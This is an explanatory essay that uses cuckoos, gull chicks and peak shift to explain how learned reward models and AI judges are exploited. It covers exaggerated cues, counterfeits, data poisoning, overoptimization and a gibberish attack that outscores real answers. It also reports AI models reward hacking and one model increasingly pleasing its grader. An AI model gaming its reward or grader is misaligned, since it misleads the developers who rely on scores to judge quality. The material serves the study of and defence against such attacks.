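# What Brood Parasites and Supernormal Stimuli Teach About Attacks on Learned Rewards

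## What it means for an outsider to exploit a learned reward

The common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*) is a brood parasite. It lays its eggs in the nests of other species, called hosts, which raise the young. About 1% of bird species can breed only this way, according to *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites* (Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore, 2014). One of the cuckoo's hosts is the reed warbler, a small songbird that nests along the reedy edges of waterways. Biologists have followed the reed warblers of Wicken Fen, in eastern England, since 1985. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports that cuckoos laid in 24% of the warblers' nests there in 1985 and in 1% by 2012, after a long decline in cuckoo numbers.

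A pair of warblers there usually lays four eggs. While they are still laying, a female cuckoo comes to the nest in the late afternoon, removes one egg, lays one of her own in its place and leaves, all in under ten seconds. Her egg needs a day less incubation than theirs, so it hatches first. Within hours the cuckoo chick, naked and still blind, pushes the warblers' eggs out of the nest, along with any chicks that have already hatched. The warblers raise no young of their own from that nest, but they feed the cuckoo chick for about 20 days in the nest and for another two weeks after it leaves, by which time it weighs several times as much as they do. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes this sequence and reviews the field experiments on it.

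These responses benefit warblers in an ordinary nest, where the eggs and the begging chick are their own, though they look absurd when a cuckoo exploits them. Biologists call a feature that triggers or guides a response a cue. The cuckoo gets the warblers' care by supplying the cues they respond to. Many AI systems now also respond to cues for what people consider a good answer, and many people who had no part in building those systems would benefit from supplying these cues without the quality they usually indicate.

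### Scores learned from comparisons

People can pick the better of two answers much more easily than they can write a rule for what makes an answer good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method best known from ChatGPT, relies on such choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's instructions. They then collect comparisons, each with a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them, and use these to train a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Preference learning is the general name for training a system on judgements of which output is better.

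To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which links the scores of two answers, $r_A$ and $r_B$, to the chance that a person picks A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% probability that the person chooses A. That rises to about 88% if A scores 2 points more than B, and about 98% if A scores 4 points more. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. When A is ahead by 2, the penalty is about 0.13 if the person chose A and about 2.13 if the person chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

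The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 points to every answer changes no prediction, and a score of 7 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatment of deep learning theory, concludes that a reward model is a proxy built from comparisons, not a measuring instrument. The score reflects whatever criteria people happened to use when comparing answers, on the kinds of answers they happened to see, which the 2026 treatment calls the sampled distribution. If the careful answers in the sample were also the long ones, the data can't separate care from length, and a long careless answer may score very well.

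The choices can also be wrong. People make them under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and two reasonable people may disagree. A labeler may favor a wrong answer because it sounds confident, a weakness that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) singles out. The reward model cannot correct these errors because it learns only from the labels.

A reward model is usually a large language model with one added layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a public collection of human comparisons and reports training reward models of this kind, along with some of a newer kind that first write a critique of the answer and then derive a score from the critique. There is no sharp line between the newer kind and an AI judge, which is a language model asked to grade or compare texts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*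 (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) sorts judges by how many texts they take in. With one text the judge gives a score, with two it states a preference, and with more it produces a ranking. The judge is often a general-purpose model with the grading criteria written into its prompt.

The judge reads its instructions and the text it is judging as parts of one input, which matters for security because whoever wrote the text has written part of that input. Besides scoring answers during training, judges are used in benchmarks, AI-assisted peer review, the filtering of training data and the monitoring of autonomous agents, according to Al Masoud and colleagues.

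Not all rewards are learned. Lambert notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also trains models on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Learned scores remain important for qualities no program can check in this way, such as style and helpfulness.

### Outsiders and reward hacking

A third party is someone who gains when the learner goes wrong and is not the learner, its trainer, or the model under training. For example, an applicant who submits a cover letter to an AI judge wants a high grade regardless of the letter's quality, and someone who sends in feedback on a chatbot may want its next version to recommend a particular product. Whether someone is a third party depends on the learner. A company that tunes its own model to score well with the judge on a public leaderboard is the model's trainer but a third party to the judge.

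Reward hacking differs from an outsider's attack in that the model being trained finds a strategy that scores highly but that its developers did not intend. It often exploits the same flaws, and it is common in 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a test by the evaluation group METR in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted reward hacking in about 80% of tries at an early set of coding tasks.

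*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, explains why exploitation of a learned reward arises so readily. It calls the model under training the main system and the reward model its helper. Training pushes the main system towards whatever the helper scores highly, so exploiting the helper's errors is, in effect, part of the training objective. This requires no malice or even understanding of the situation, since the "adversary" may be just the optimisation procedure.

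A model under training gets an enormous number of scored attempts, whereas an outsider, such as a job applicant, may get one attempt and never see the grade. But the applicant can plan, read about how such judges work and practise on a similar one at home. FAR.AI's analysis ranks how much information the main system has about its helper, from a general idea of the evaluation method, through the ability to query the helper, to possession of its source code and weights. The same scale applies to outsiders, and a defence that works against an attacker with only a general idea of the method may be worthless against one who has the code and weights.

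The remedies also differ. Developers who catch their own model reward hacking can stop the run, fix the reward and train again. They cannot retrain an outsider, such as an applicant, but they can fix the flaw that both exploit. For example, if a reward model overrates a confident tone, training with it pushes the developers' model towards that tone, and any outsider who adopts the tone also scores well.

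The warblers' own chick and the cuckoo chick differ in a similar way. A warbler chick that begs harder than its hunger warrants also exploits its parents' feeding rule, as an insider. But it shares genes with its parents and nestmates, so exhausting the parents would harm its own genetic interests. A cuckoo chick has no such stake in the warblers' future broods. The comparison with reward hacking is limited because a model under training has no kin and nothing like that restraint, so the warbler chick is a much safer insider than the model.

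### Three points of attack

An outsider can exploit a learned reward through the range over which the learner relies on a cue, the item the learner faces when it decides, or the experience it learned from.

Begging calls normally reflect how hungry a chick is, and parents feed accordingly. *Tricking Parents* (Rojas Ripari, Ursino and colleagues, 2021), a review of how parasitic chicks manipulate their hosts, describes exaggerated begging as widespread, with the parasite using the same signal as host chicks but faster or more intensely. The parasite doesn't need to look like the host's own chicks, because it exploits a parental response that keeps rising beyond the levels at which the signal was informative. The extreme case is the supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated or artificial cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. A reward model fitted to answers of ordinary length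 and tone is open to similar exploitation because it also scores answers far outside that range.

A counterfeit, unlike an exaggerated stimulus, stays within the normal range and passes for something it is not. In 1985 and 1986, researchers put painted resin eggs into reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen. Thorogood and Davies report that the warblers rejected 31 of 42 eggs that looked clearly unlike their own, but only 1 of 25 that resembled their own. The successful fakes fell within the range the birds accept and had no exaggerated features. For an AI judge, the equivalent is a text that has the features of good work without being good work.

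Rojas Ripari and colleagues adopt a similar division from earlier work by Davies, between "trickery", which gets a parasitic chick accepted as the host's own, and "tuning", which gets it fed well once it is accepted. They warn that the boundary blurs, and their example of African *Vidua* finches shows how. The chicks closely match the mouth markings of their hosts' chicks, but some also exaggerate one feature by having larger palate spots. It is not yet known whether the larger spots bring in more food.

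A third kind of attack corrupts the learner's experience. Unlike the other two, it changes the learner, and the attacker profits later. Davies describes how this could happen with eggs. A young bird that a cuckoo parasitises at its first breeding attempt may learn the foreign egg as one of its own and accept eggs like it from then on, which biologists call misimprinting. The equivalent in AI is poisoning, in which an attacker plants false comparisons or feedback so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. Inspecting items more carefully at the moment of decision does little good against these attacks, because the learner's standard for judging them has been corrupted.

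### Inherited responses and learned ones

Not every response in the nest is learned, and this limits what each can teach about AI. Feeding a begging chick appears to be inherited. Hosts of the common cuckoo accept any foreign chick in the nest, even hosts that throw out odd eggs. Birds also feed other species' young outside brood parasitism. *First Discovery on Interspecific Parental Care of Siberian Stonechat (Saxicola maurus) Nestlings* reports that 107 species have been recorded doing this, and loud begging is one proposed cause.

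The case that parents inherit their feeding rule rests more on how general the behaviour is than on direct genetic evidence. In *The quantitative genetic basis of offspring solicitation and parental response*, Kolliker, Brinkhof and colleagues (2000) swapped great tit nestlings between nests and played recorded begging calls to the parents. Mothers brought more food in response, but fathers did not. Mothers whose own offspring called more intensely also responded more strongly, which suggests a genetic link. *Parental effort and response to nestling begging in the house sparrow* (2010) found that, across four generations, the rate at which parents delivered food was heritable but their response to changes in begging was not. This does not refute an inherited feeding rule, because heritability measures whether differences between individuals run in families, and a response that all sparrows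 share would show little heritability.

Experiments with model eggs, which Davies reviews, indicate that hosts learn what their own eggs look like and reject eggs that look different. Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, tested great reed warblers of known age in Hungary. Seven of eight first-time breeders accepted the foreign eggs, while older birds rejected more, and rejected more still when tested again later in the same laying period. These results are consistent with learning, but older birds have also seen more cuckoos, and the samples are small. The researchers say they did not test learning directly. Earlier work on the same population points against learning, because birds whose freshly laid eggs were painted with extra spots did not come to accept spotted eggs. Hosts may also rely partly on picking out the odd egg in the clutch,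 which requires no memory of their own.

Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023) report a cleaner test in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, because they assigned nests to treatments at random. They gave American robins either a speckled model egg like a parasitic cowbird's or a blue one like the robins' own, then added a deep blue egg to each nest a day later. Robins that had seen the cowbird-like egg rejected the deep blue egg in 18 of 23 nests, compared with 9 of 20 for the others, so experience affects the decision. It is less certain how first-time breeders form their standard for judging eggs, and Xu and colleagues call the experimental evidence on this sparse.

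The closest parallels to preference learning are therefore learned responses, especially egg recognition. A reward model learns its standard from examples, so someone who controls the examples can change the standard. An inherited feeding rule cannot be changed this way within a bird's lifetime, but it can still help explain exaggeration and counterfeits, because a trained reward model with fixed parameters also applies a fixed rule to every input. The egg comparison is still loose, even setting aside the wider dispute over biological analogies for AI. A warbler learns what its own eggs look like from the eggs it sees, without being told which are better, whereas a reward model learns from pairs in which someone has already labeled the better option.

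## Why an exaggerated fake can beat the real thing

A herring gull chick pecks at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his co-workers tested which features of the parent trigger the pecking. They held model heads in front of newly hatched chicks, changed one feature at a time and counted the pecks. Biologists still disputed the idea behind this work, that certain conspicuous features act as "releasers" of a response in another animal. One critic had argued that the evidence hardly justified it even as a working hypothesis. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, defended the idea but agreed that more experiments were needed.

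In 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that the chicks' favourite model looked nothing like a gull. It was a slender red rod, much longer than a bill, that tapered to a point and had three white bands near that end. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with chicks of a related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. The 31 chicks had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. On average, they pecked at the rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds, about a quarter more than the 17.1 times they pecked at a flat card model of an adult's head in profile. That advantage is smaller than the rod's fame might suggest.

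Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the red patch looks long and narrow, and that the rod exaggerates this view. Ross-Smith tested this explanation with a card model of the head as seen from below. It drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the profile. The explanation also cannot account for why chicks of several gull species whose adults have no red patch prefer such rods. Ross-Smith found somewhat better support for the idea that the rod resembles food. Her chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped, as many worms are, and earlier researchers had noticed that chicks peep at realistic heads but peck at rods almost in silence. If so, the most famous supernormal stimulus may work more by exaggerating a worm than by exaggerating a parent. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is instead an accident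 of how the chick's nervous system is built.

Tinbergen's other well-known finding, that chicks prefer a red patch to patches of other colours, is less straightforward than textbooks suggest. In his original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch. He later blamed the design, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than the others and the chicks may have lost interest in it. According to an account on the photo-journal page *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he then showed red and black equally often, found that chicks preferred red, and used this result to correct the original figures. His 1951 and 1953 books no longer mentioned the correction.

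Tinbergen's guess was not fully tested until some sixty years later, when ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran the experiment two ways with replicas of the original models. When they showed red more often than the other colours, the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately and it was not their favourite. When they showed every model equally often, the chicks preferred red, and the order of the other colours stayed the same. These results showed that Tinbergen had guessed correctly.

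### Eggs that gulls prefer to their own

A gull that finds an egg just outside its nest rolls it back in, so an experimenter can set out two model eggs and see which one the bird retrieves. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, and Rudolf Drent led a group at Groningen that studied herring gulls this way. Their work took twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, according to Ruwet (1999), in *L’univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*. Baerends and his students took about 200 decorated fakes, along with square eggs and giant ones, to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*.

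Baerends and Drent tried models from half to twice the length of a normal egg. The gulls were more likely to retrieve larger models, but they also had a weaker preference for the normal size. The researchers attributed this to fear of the biggest models. The gulls preferred green models to brown ones, even though real eggs usually have a background colour close to brown. They also preferred darker, smaller and more numerous speckles. In the choice tests, each feature added separately to a model's appeal, although according to the university's page, the effect came from size and shape, with colour and speckling less important.

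The effects added up, so the researchers could combine them. A green model one and a half times the size of a real egg, with dense dark speckles, clearly beat a real egg. Davies describes the successful model as only slightly larger and more finely speckled than the gulls' own eggs, and notes that cuckoo eggs also tend to be larger and more finely speckled than those of their hosts. A perfect copy may therefore not be the best egg for a cuckoo to lay. The comparison only suggests this, because a cuckoo is much bigger than its hosts and might lay a bigger egg for that reason alone.

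Ross-Smith lists oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers among the birds that, like herring gulls, respond more strongly to some unnatural size or colour of egg. The herring gull's preference is less puzzling because herring gulls have faced little evolutionary pressure to recognise their eggs precisely. In an ordinary colony, a gull never meets a green egg one and a half times the normal size, so the preference does no harm. Reed warblers, which do face foreign eggs, throw out many of those that look wrong.

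### How a response comes to peak past the good example

Experimental psychologists found a similar effect by training animals. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus also responds to similar ones, but less strongly the more they differ from the original. *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, a review of tests for emotional states in animals, calls this decline a generalisation gradient. If the animal also learns that a similar stimulus brings punishment or no reward, a second gradient forms around that stimulus and works against the first.

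*Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* gives the case of pigeons trained to respond to a light of one colour and not to a light of another. It represents the two gradients as a positive and a negative bell curve. Suppose that $x$ is the amount of some feature, that the rewarded example has $x = 10$, and that the unrewarded one has $x = 8$ and half as strong an effect. The response is then

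$$f(x) = e^{-(x-10)^2/8} - 0.5\,e^{-(x-8)^2/8}$$

At the rewarded value of 10, the response is about 0.70. The maximum, about 0.74, lies near $x = 10.6$, a value the animal has never met. Every value between 10 and about 11.2 gets a stronger response than the rewarded value itself. The positive curve peaks at 10, so a small step to the right barely lowers it. The negative curve is still falling steeply there, so the same step, which moves away from the bad example, lowers it more. Psychologists call the result peak shift.

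The shift depends on where the bad example lies. If it were at 4 instead of 8, the peak would move only to about 10.03. If there were a second, equally strong bad example at 12, the two would cancel out and the peak would return to exactly 10. *When time matters*, a 2026 study of conditioning, predicted no peak shift for this reason, because its design had a negative example on each side of the positive one. It also cites a human experiment with the same kind of design that found no peak shift.

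The effect can be weak in real animals. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, a 2023 study, used a series of six stimuli, A to F, and trained bumblebees that C was good and F was bad. The bees then visited B, which is further from F than C is, about as often as C. This weak shift fits the worked example, in which the response also drops quickly beyond the peak, to 0.13 by $x = 14$. Peak shift alone would favour a fake that exaggerates the feature a little but penalise one that exaggerates it a lot.

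Some responses have no such peak. *Endless forms of sexual selection*, a review of mate choice, distinguishes peak-shifted gradients from open-ended ones, where the response keeps growing with the feature. The simplest example is a score that rises in a straight line, $r(x) = wx$. With $w = 1$, answers at 10 and 8 score two points apart, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88% chance that a person prefers the first, which may match the training data well. The same line implies that an answer at 20 would beat the one at 10 with a probability of 99.995%, although no one compared them. The two examples could not have corrected this prediction, because both lie below 20.

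Comparisons of answers easily become one-sided in this way. If the careful answers are also the longer ones, the reward model is never trained on a case where the longer answer loses. Adding overlong answers that people rejected would be like adding the bad example at 12, and would help only for features that someone had thought to exaggerate. The straight line is also a simplification. The last layer of a typical reward model is linear, but it follows many nonlinear layers, so the score may rise with a feature for a while and then behave quite differently.

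### Preferences that no one has tested

Peak shift acts on features the learner has already met, so it cannot explain why female least auklets, small seabirds whose males have no crest, prefer males that experimenters have given one. Ross-Smith cites this case along with Hailman's experiment on laughing gulls. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman used Tinbergen and Perdeck's method of counting pecks at painted cardboard heads. The chicks pecked at the tip of the bill on models of their own species, but on a model of an American herring gull they also pecked at the red patch on the bill, so they had a response ready for a feature their parents lacked.

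In 1993, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak offered an explanation using small artificial neural networks as stand-ins for an animal's recognition system. As Ross-Smith summarises this line of work, a system adapted to the few signals it encounters may by chance react more strongly to one it has never encountered, a preference that stays hidden until such a signal appears. If signals can evolve too, they drift towards these preferences and become exaggerated, even when the exaggeration carries no useful information. Simulations with a handful of artificial cells show that this can happen, but they don't show that it accounts for any particular crest or tail. The logic doesn't depend on the size of the network, because training fixes a network's responses to the examples it gets and leaves an enormous number of other responses to chance.

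To make an image that a modern network responds to strongly, researchers can start from a random image, calculate how a small change to each part of it would affect the response, make the changes that raise it, and repeat. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, did this with a model that predicts brain activity from what a person is watching. They generated still images meant to strongly activate the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds to faces. After 3,000 steps the images had recognisable eyes, noses and jaws, in odd arrangements. The best had a predicted activation of 0.34, about four times the 0.08 predicted for a photograph of an actual face.

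No one showed these images to a person in a scanner, so they are exaggerated stimuli for the model but only perhaps for the brain. When Bladon and Bent let the optimiser use colour, it added a fine texture that raised the model's predicted response without making the image more face-like, a sign that it was partly exploiting the model. They cite 2019 experiments that found the same effect in living brains, by Walker and colleagues in mice and by Bashivan and colleagues in macaques. Both groups used a model to build images that made some visual neurons fire more strongly than natural images did. Evolved visual systems can therefore also respond more strongly to an artificial image than to anything they ordinarily see.

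### Pushing a reward model past its range

Training a language model against a reward model is a search of this kind, with text instead of images. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this search in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimised answers against the imitations. As optimisation continued, the imitations' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

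For the simplest method, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, they found that a short formula fitted the large model's score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical distance, and measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. The learned score doesn't peak at the same point, so developers can't tell from it that quality has started to fall.

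Those experiments used models far smaller than today's, but later work has mostly extended the finding. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies showing that reward models favour long, flattering or persuasive answers, and that two reward models trained on the same data can disagree widely about unfamiliar text. Rogero describes a 2026 experiment in which OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research gave the model o3 conflicting beliefs about what its users, developers and grader wanted. As training progressed, o3 increasingly did what it believed the grader wanted. This habit is more general than favouring long answers, because it could lead a model to look for whatever its current grader overrates.

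In most of this work, the overrated text still reads like an answer, and even the short stock phrases that raise an AI judge's grade are ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model would also overrate obvious nonsense. Language models handle text as tokens, which are numbered fragments of words. In the experiment, an attacking model wrote a normal answer as a list of token numbers, and a fixed mapping turned the list into meaningless text by looking up the numbers in either another model's vocabulary or a randomly shuffled vocabulary. The reward model scored this text, and reinforcement learning made the attacking model more likely to produce whatever scored well.

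The training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations. For the test, the attacking model produced eight texts for each of 100 new prompts, and the researchers compared the texts' scores with those of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5. They attacked two reward models, one built on Meta's Llama and one on Alibaba's Qwen. The Llama-based one had come first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well reward models pick the better answer.

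| Text | Mean score, Llama-based reward model | Mean score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimised gibberish, other vocabulary | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Optimised gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 14.81 |

The two columns have different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column. Against the Llama-based model, all 800 texts from the shuffled vocabulary outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. In the other three attacks, between 93% and 98% did. Taken literally, the Bradley–Terry formula would turn the 26-point gap in the Llama column into an absurd prediction that the chance of a person preferring GPT-5's answer to the gibberish is about four in a trillion.

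High scores came only from particular patterns that the search had to find, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain them. The random tokens in the table scored badly, and so did the attacking model's output before training, which averaged −18.15 with the shuffled vocabulary. The gibberish is closer to the auklet's crest than to the gull's big egg, because it exaggerates nothing that good answers have.

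The score also did not climb steadily with length. In the attack on the Llama-based model that used the other vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues scored the texts after cutting them off at various points. Pieces of up to 1,792 tokens all scored below GPT-5's average, with the longest scoring about 7 points. The complete texts of 2,048 tokens scored above 30. A developer who tested only shorter samples of the same gibberish would have concluded that the reward model handled it well.

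To run the attack, an outsider needs no access to the reward model's inner workings but does need 512 scores from it for every step of training. Someone who submits one text and never sees the grade could not run it against that system, though they might run it against a public reward model and hope that the result carries over. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether gibberish made for one of their targets also fooled the other. A developer's own training run does supply the necessary scores, but developers commonly penalise a model under training for drifting far from its starting point, and Zhang and colleagues switched off that penalty for the attack.

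### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a much milder case that reached the public, in which the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. It dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The rise did not look alarming at the time, but mentions of creatures jumped again with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for a cause.

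OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated among people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. When its staff compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words, the reward tended to favour the answers with them in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

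The developers had wanted playfulness, and creature metaphors are an easy way to be playful. As with the gulls' speckles, the cue had probably accompanied the real thing often enough to count in its own right, though OpenAI's account does not establish why the reward came to favour these particular words. The company applied the reward only in the Nerdy setting, yet as creature words became more common there, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples outside it. Some of the model's answers then became training examples for later models, which made the words more common still. OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in GPT-5.5's training data, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

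OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins. No outsider had planted the preference or stood to gain from it. A learned reward can therefore produce an exaggerated cue without an attacker, and a strange preference in a deployed system is not by itself evidence of tampering. The case also shows that a harmless-looking preference can survive for months among people who see the output every day. About four months passed between the first clear signs and the retirement of the personality.

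### How much exaggeration a host will accept

A single goblin passed for charm, but their number gave them away. Exaggeration that goes far enough becomes a cue by which others can recognise the exaggerator. In *Parasites and Supernormal Manipulation*, Holen and colleagues (2001) used a game-theory model to work out what this implies for a brood parasite.

In the model, parasites send a signal that hosts normally benefit from answering, and they can send it more intensely than the hosts' own young do. A more intense signal may extract more care, but hosts can evolve to reject any signaller above a certain intensity. Holen and colleagues found only one combination of strategies that, once common, no rival strategy could displace. In it, hosts accept every signaller and parasites signal at the intensity that suits them best. This combination is stable only if that intensity lies below a threshold.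 Above the threshold, hosts that reject intense signallers as parasites do better than hosts that accept everyone, and they spread.

How much exaggeration hosts tolerate depends on how common parasites are. When parasites are rare, an unusually insistent chick is most likely the host's own, so rejecting it usually harms the host. When parasites are common, the same chick is more likely to be a parasite, so hosts tolerate less exaggeration. The model therefore predicts that strong exaggeration can last only where parasitism is infrequent. Exaggeration can also fail for simpler reasons. Tian, Han and colleagues found in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* that barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, fed their young less when they heard a cuckoo chick's calls.

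The threshold in this model exists because hosts can also respond by rejecting, and those that reject well leave more offspring. A reward model on its own only gives a score. In the gibberish experiment, the attacking model's text scored far higher than real answers, and nothing in the set-up penalized extreme scores. An outsider who submits text to such a system has no reason to limit the exaggeration, but one who expects a person to read it too must keep the exaggeration within what that reader will accept.

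## How cuckoo chicks and predators' lures set off the wrong response

A common cuckoo chick gets about as much food from a pair of reed warblers as a whole brood of warbler chicks would. In the 1990s a group at Cambridge tested the parts of the chick's display separately, much as Tinbergen had done with model heads, and found that its call explained much more than its size and colour did. Naturalists had long attributed the feeding to exaggerated features, namely the chick's enormous size next to its foster parents, its bright red open mouth and its intense begging.

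### One chick that sounds like a brood

Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*, found that a chick's large size is not enough to make reed warblers bring it as much food as they bring to a cuckoo. The researchers replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick of the same mass as a cuckoo. The warblers accepted the substitutes, as they accept any chick in the nest, but brought them less food than they bring to a cuckoo, and about as much as they bring to one chick of their own.

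The substitutes also called much more slowly than a cuckoo. A single warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a blackbird or thrush chick about once, a whole warbler brood about 3.6 times, and a lone cuckoo about 5.6 times. When the researchers played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker by the nest, the warblers fed the blackbird or thrush as much as they would a cuckoo. According to Davies, recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect.

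To check whether any extra noise would make the parents work harder, the researchers played recordings at nests with ordinary warbler broods. Feeding increased when they played the calls of a cuckoo or a brood, but not when they played those of one warbler chick. A thrush beside a loudspeaker has neither a cuckoo's body nor its mouth, so these experiments separate the effect of the call from that of the rest of the chick. The recordings combined the rate of calling with the pitch and shape of the notes, so the effects of these features can't be separated.

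### What the parents add up

Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, showed that reed warbler parents combine the calls they hear with what they see, mainly the area of open mouth (the gape area). The two signals together indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either alone. The cuckoo's visual display is deficient because it has one mouth where a brood has several, so it must call more to get a brood's worth of care.

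A simple sum illustrates how this can work. Let $G$ be the gape area and $C$ the call rate, each divided by its value for a normal warbler brood, and suppose that parents give the two equal weight:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{G}{G_{\text{brood}}} + \frac{C}{C_{\text{brood}}}\right)$$

A normal brood then has a feeding rate $F$ of 1. The cuckoo calls 5.6 times a second and the brood 3.6 times, a ratio of 1.56, so the cuckoo's feeding rate is also 1 if its gape area is 44% of the brood's. A thrush chick with the same gape area as the cuckoo and one call a second reaches only 0.36. The equal weights are invented. With the thrush's own calls included, the sum predicts a feeding rate of 1.14 when a loudspeaker adds cuckoo calls and 0.86 when it adds a brood's calls. The two recordings worked equally well, so the real rule must be somewhat different.

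The 1998 paper described the cuckoo's call as mimicking a brood. A year later, Kilner and colleagues concluded that the cuckoo succeeds by "tuning into the sensory predispositions of its hosts" and not by mimicking the brood's signals. A cuckoo that copied a brood's calls exactly would be underfed, because it would still lack the other mouths. It makes up for having too little gape by calling more than a brood would, so that its total signal matches the brood's. A parent that only adds the signals together cannot notice this, though it could if it checked each one against its normal range. An AI judge that adds marks for separate qualities into one grade has a similar weakness, because a high mark for one quality can hide a low mark for another.

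Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, tested several other possible reasons for the fast call. If the call stopped hosts from rejecting the chick, it should not depend much on hunger, but the cuckoos' begging rose and fell with hunger and served only to get food. The cuckoos also did not need more food than a warbler brood. They grew at about the same rate as four warblers together, and more slowly than a blackbird chick.

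It was less clear whether cuckoos are greedier than host chicks. In theory they should be, because they have no relatives in the nest. Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) cite a cross-species comparison in which chicks begged more intensely when they were likely to be less closely related to their nestmates. However, Kilner and Davies found that cuckoos got more food relative to their need by one measure but not by another.

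Davies suggests that a cuckoo chick may limit its demands out of self-interest. Reed warblers can work harder for a short time, as they do when experimenters enlarge their broods, but the cuckoo depends on them for about five weeks. Extracting more food today may not benefit the chick if its hosts cannot keep up the effort.

A warbler chick that called like a cuckoo would bear all the harm from the calling but share the extra food with its nestmates. The cuckoo has already thrown its competitors out, so it gets all the extra food. This may explain why the parents' own young do not call this way, although researchers have not yet established how much fast calling harms either chick.

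### More than one chick, but not always more than a brood

Whether a cuckoo chick counts as a supernormal stimulus depends on what it is compared with. In *Does supernormal stimulus influence parental behaviour of the cuckoo's host?*, Grim and Honza (2001) compared reed warbler nests that held a cuckoo with nests that held warbler chicks. Parents brought more food to a cuckoo than to a single warbler chick of the same size. This fits the idea of a supernormal stimulus, but it fits equally well with the cuckoo's calls making up for the missing mouths, because a chick that sounds like a brood should get more food than one ordinary chick. The comparison also applies only to young cuckoos, since they soon outgrow any warbler chick.

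Grim and Honza also found that foster parents brought longer prey as the cuckoo grew, until it outweighed an average brood of three or four warblers near fledging. After that, the prey became shorter. The proportion of small prey, which is less efficient to collect, first fell and then rose. This pattern would be expected if the parents became less selective while trying to meet a demand larger than any normal brood's. It supports the idea that the cuckoo's demand is unusually large late in its growth, but a big chick that is still hungry could produce the same pattern without an irresistible signal.

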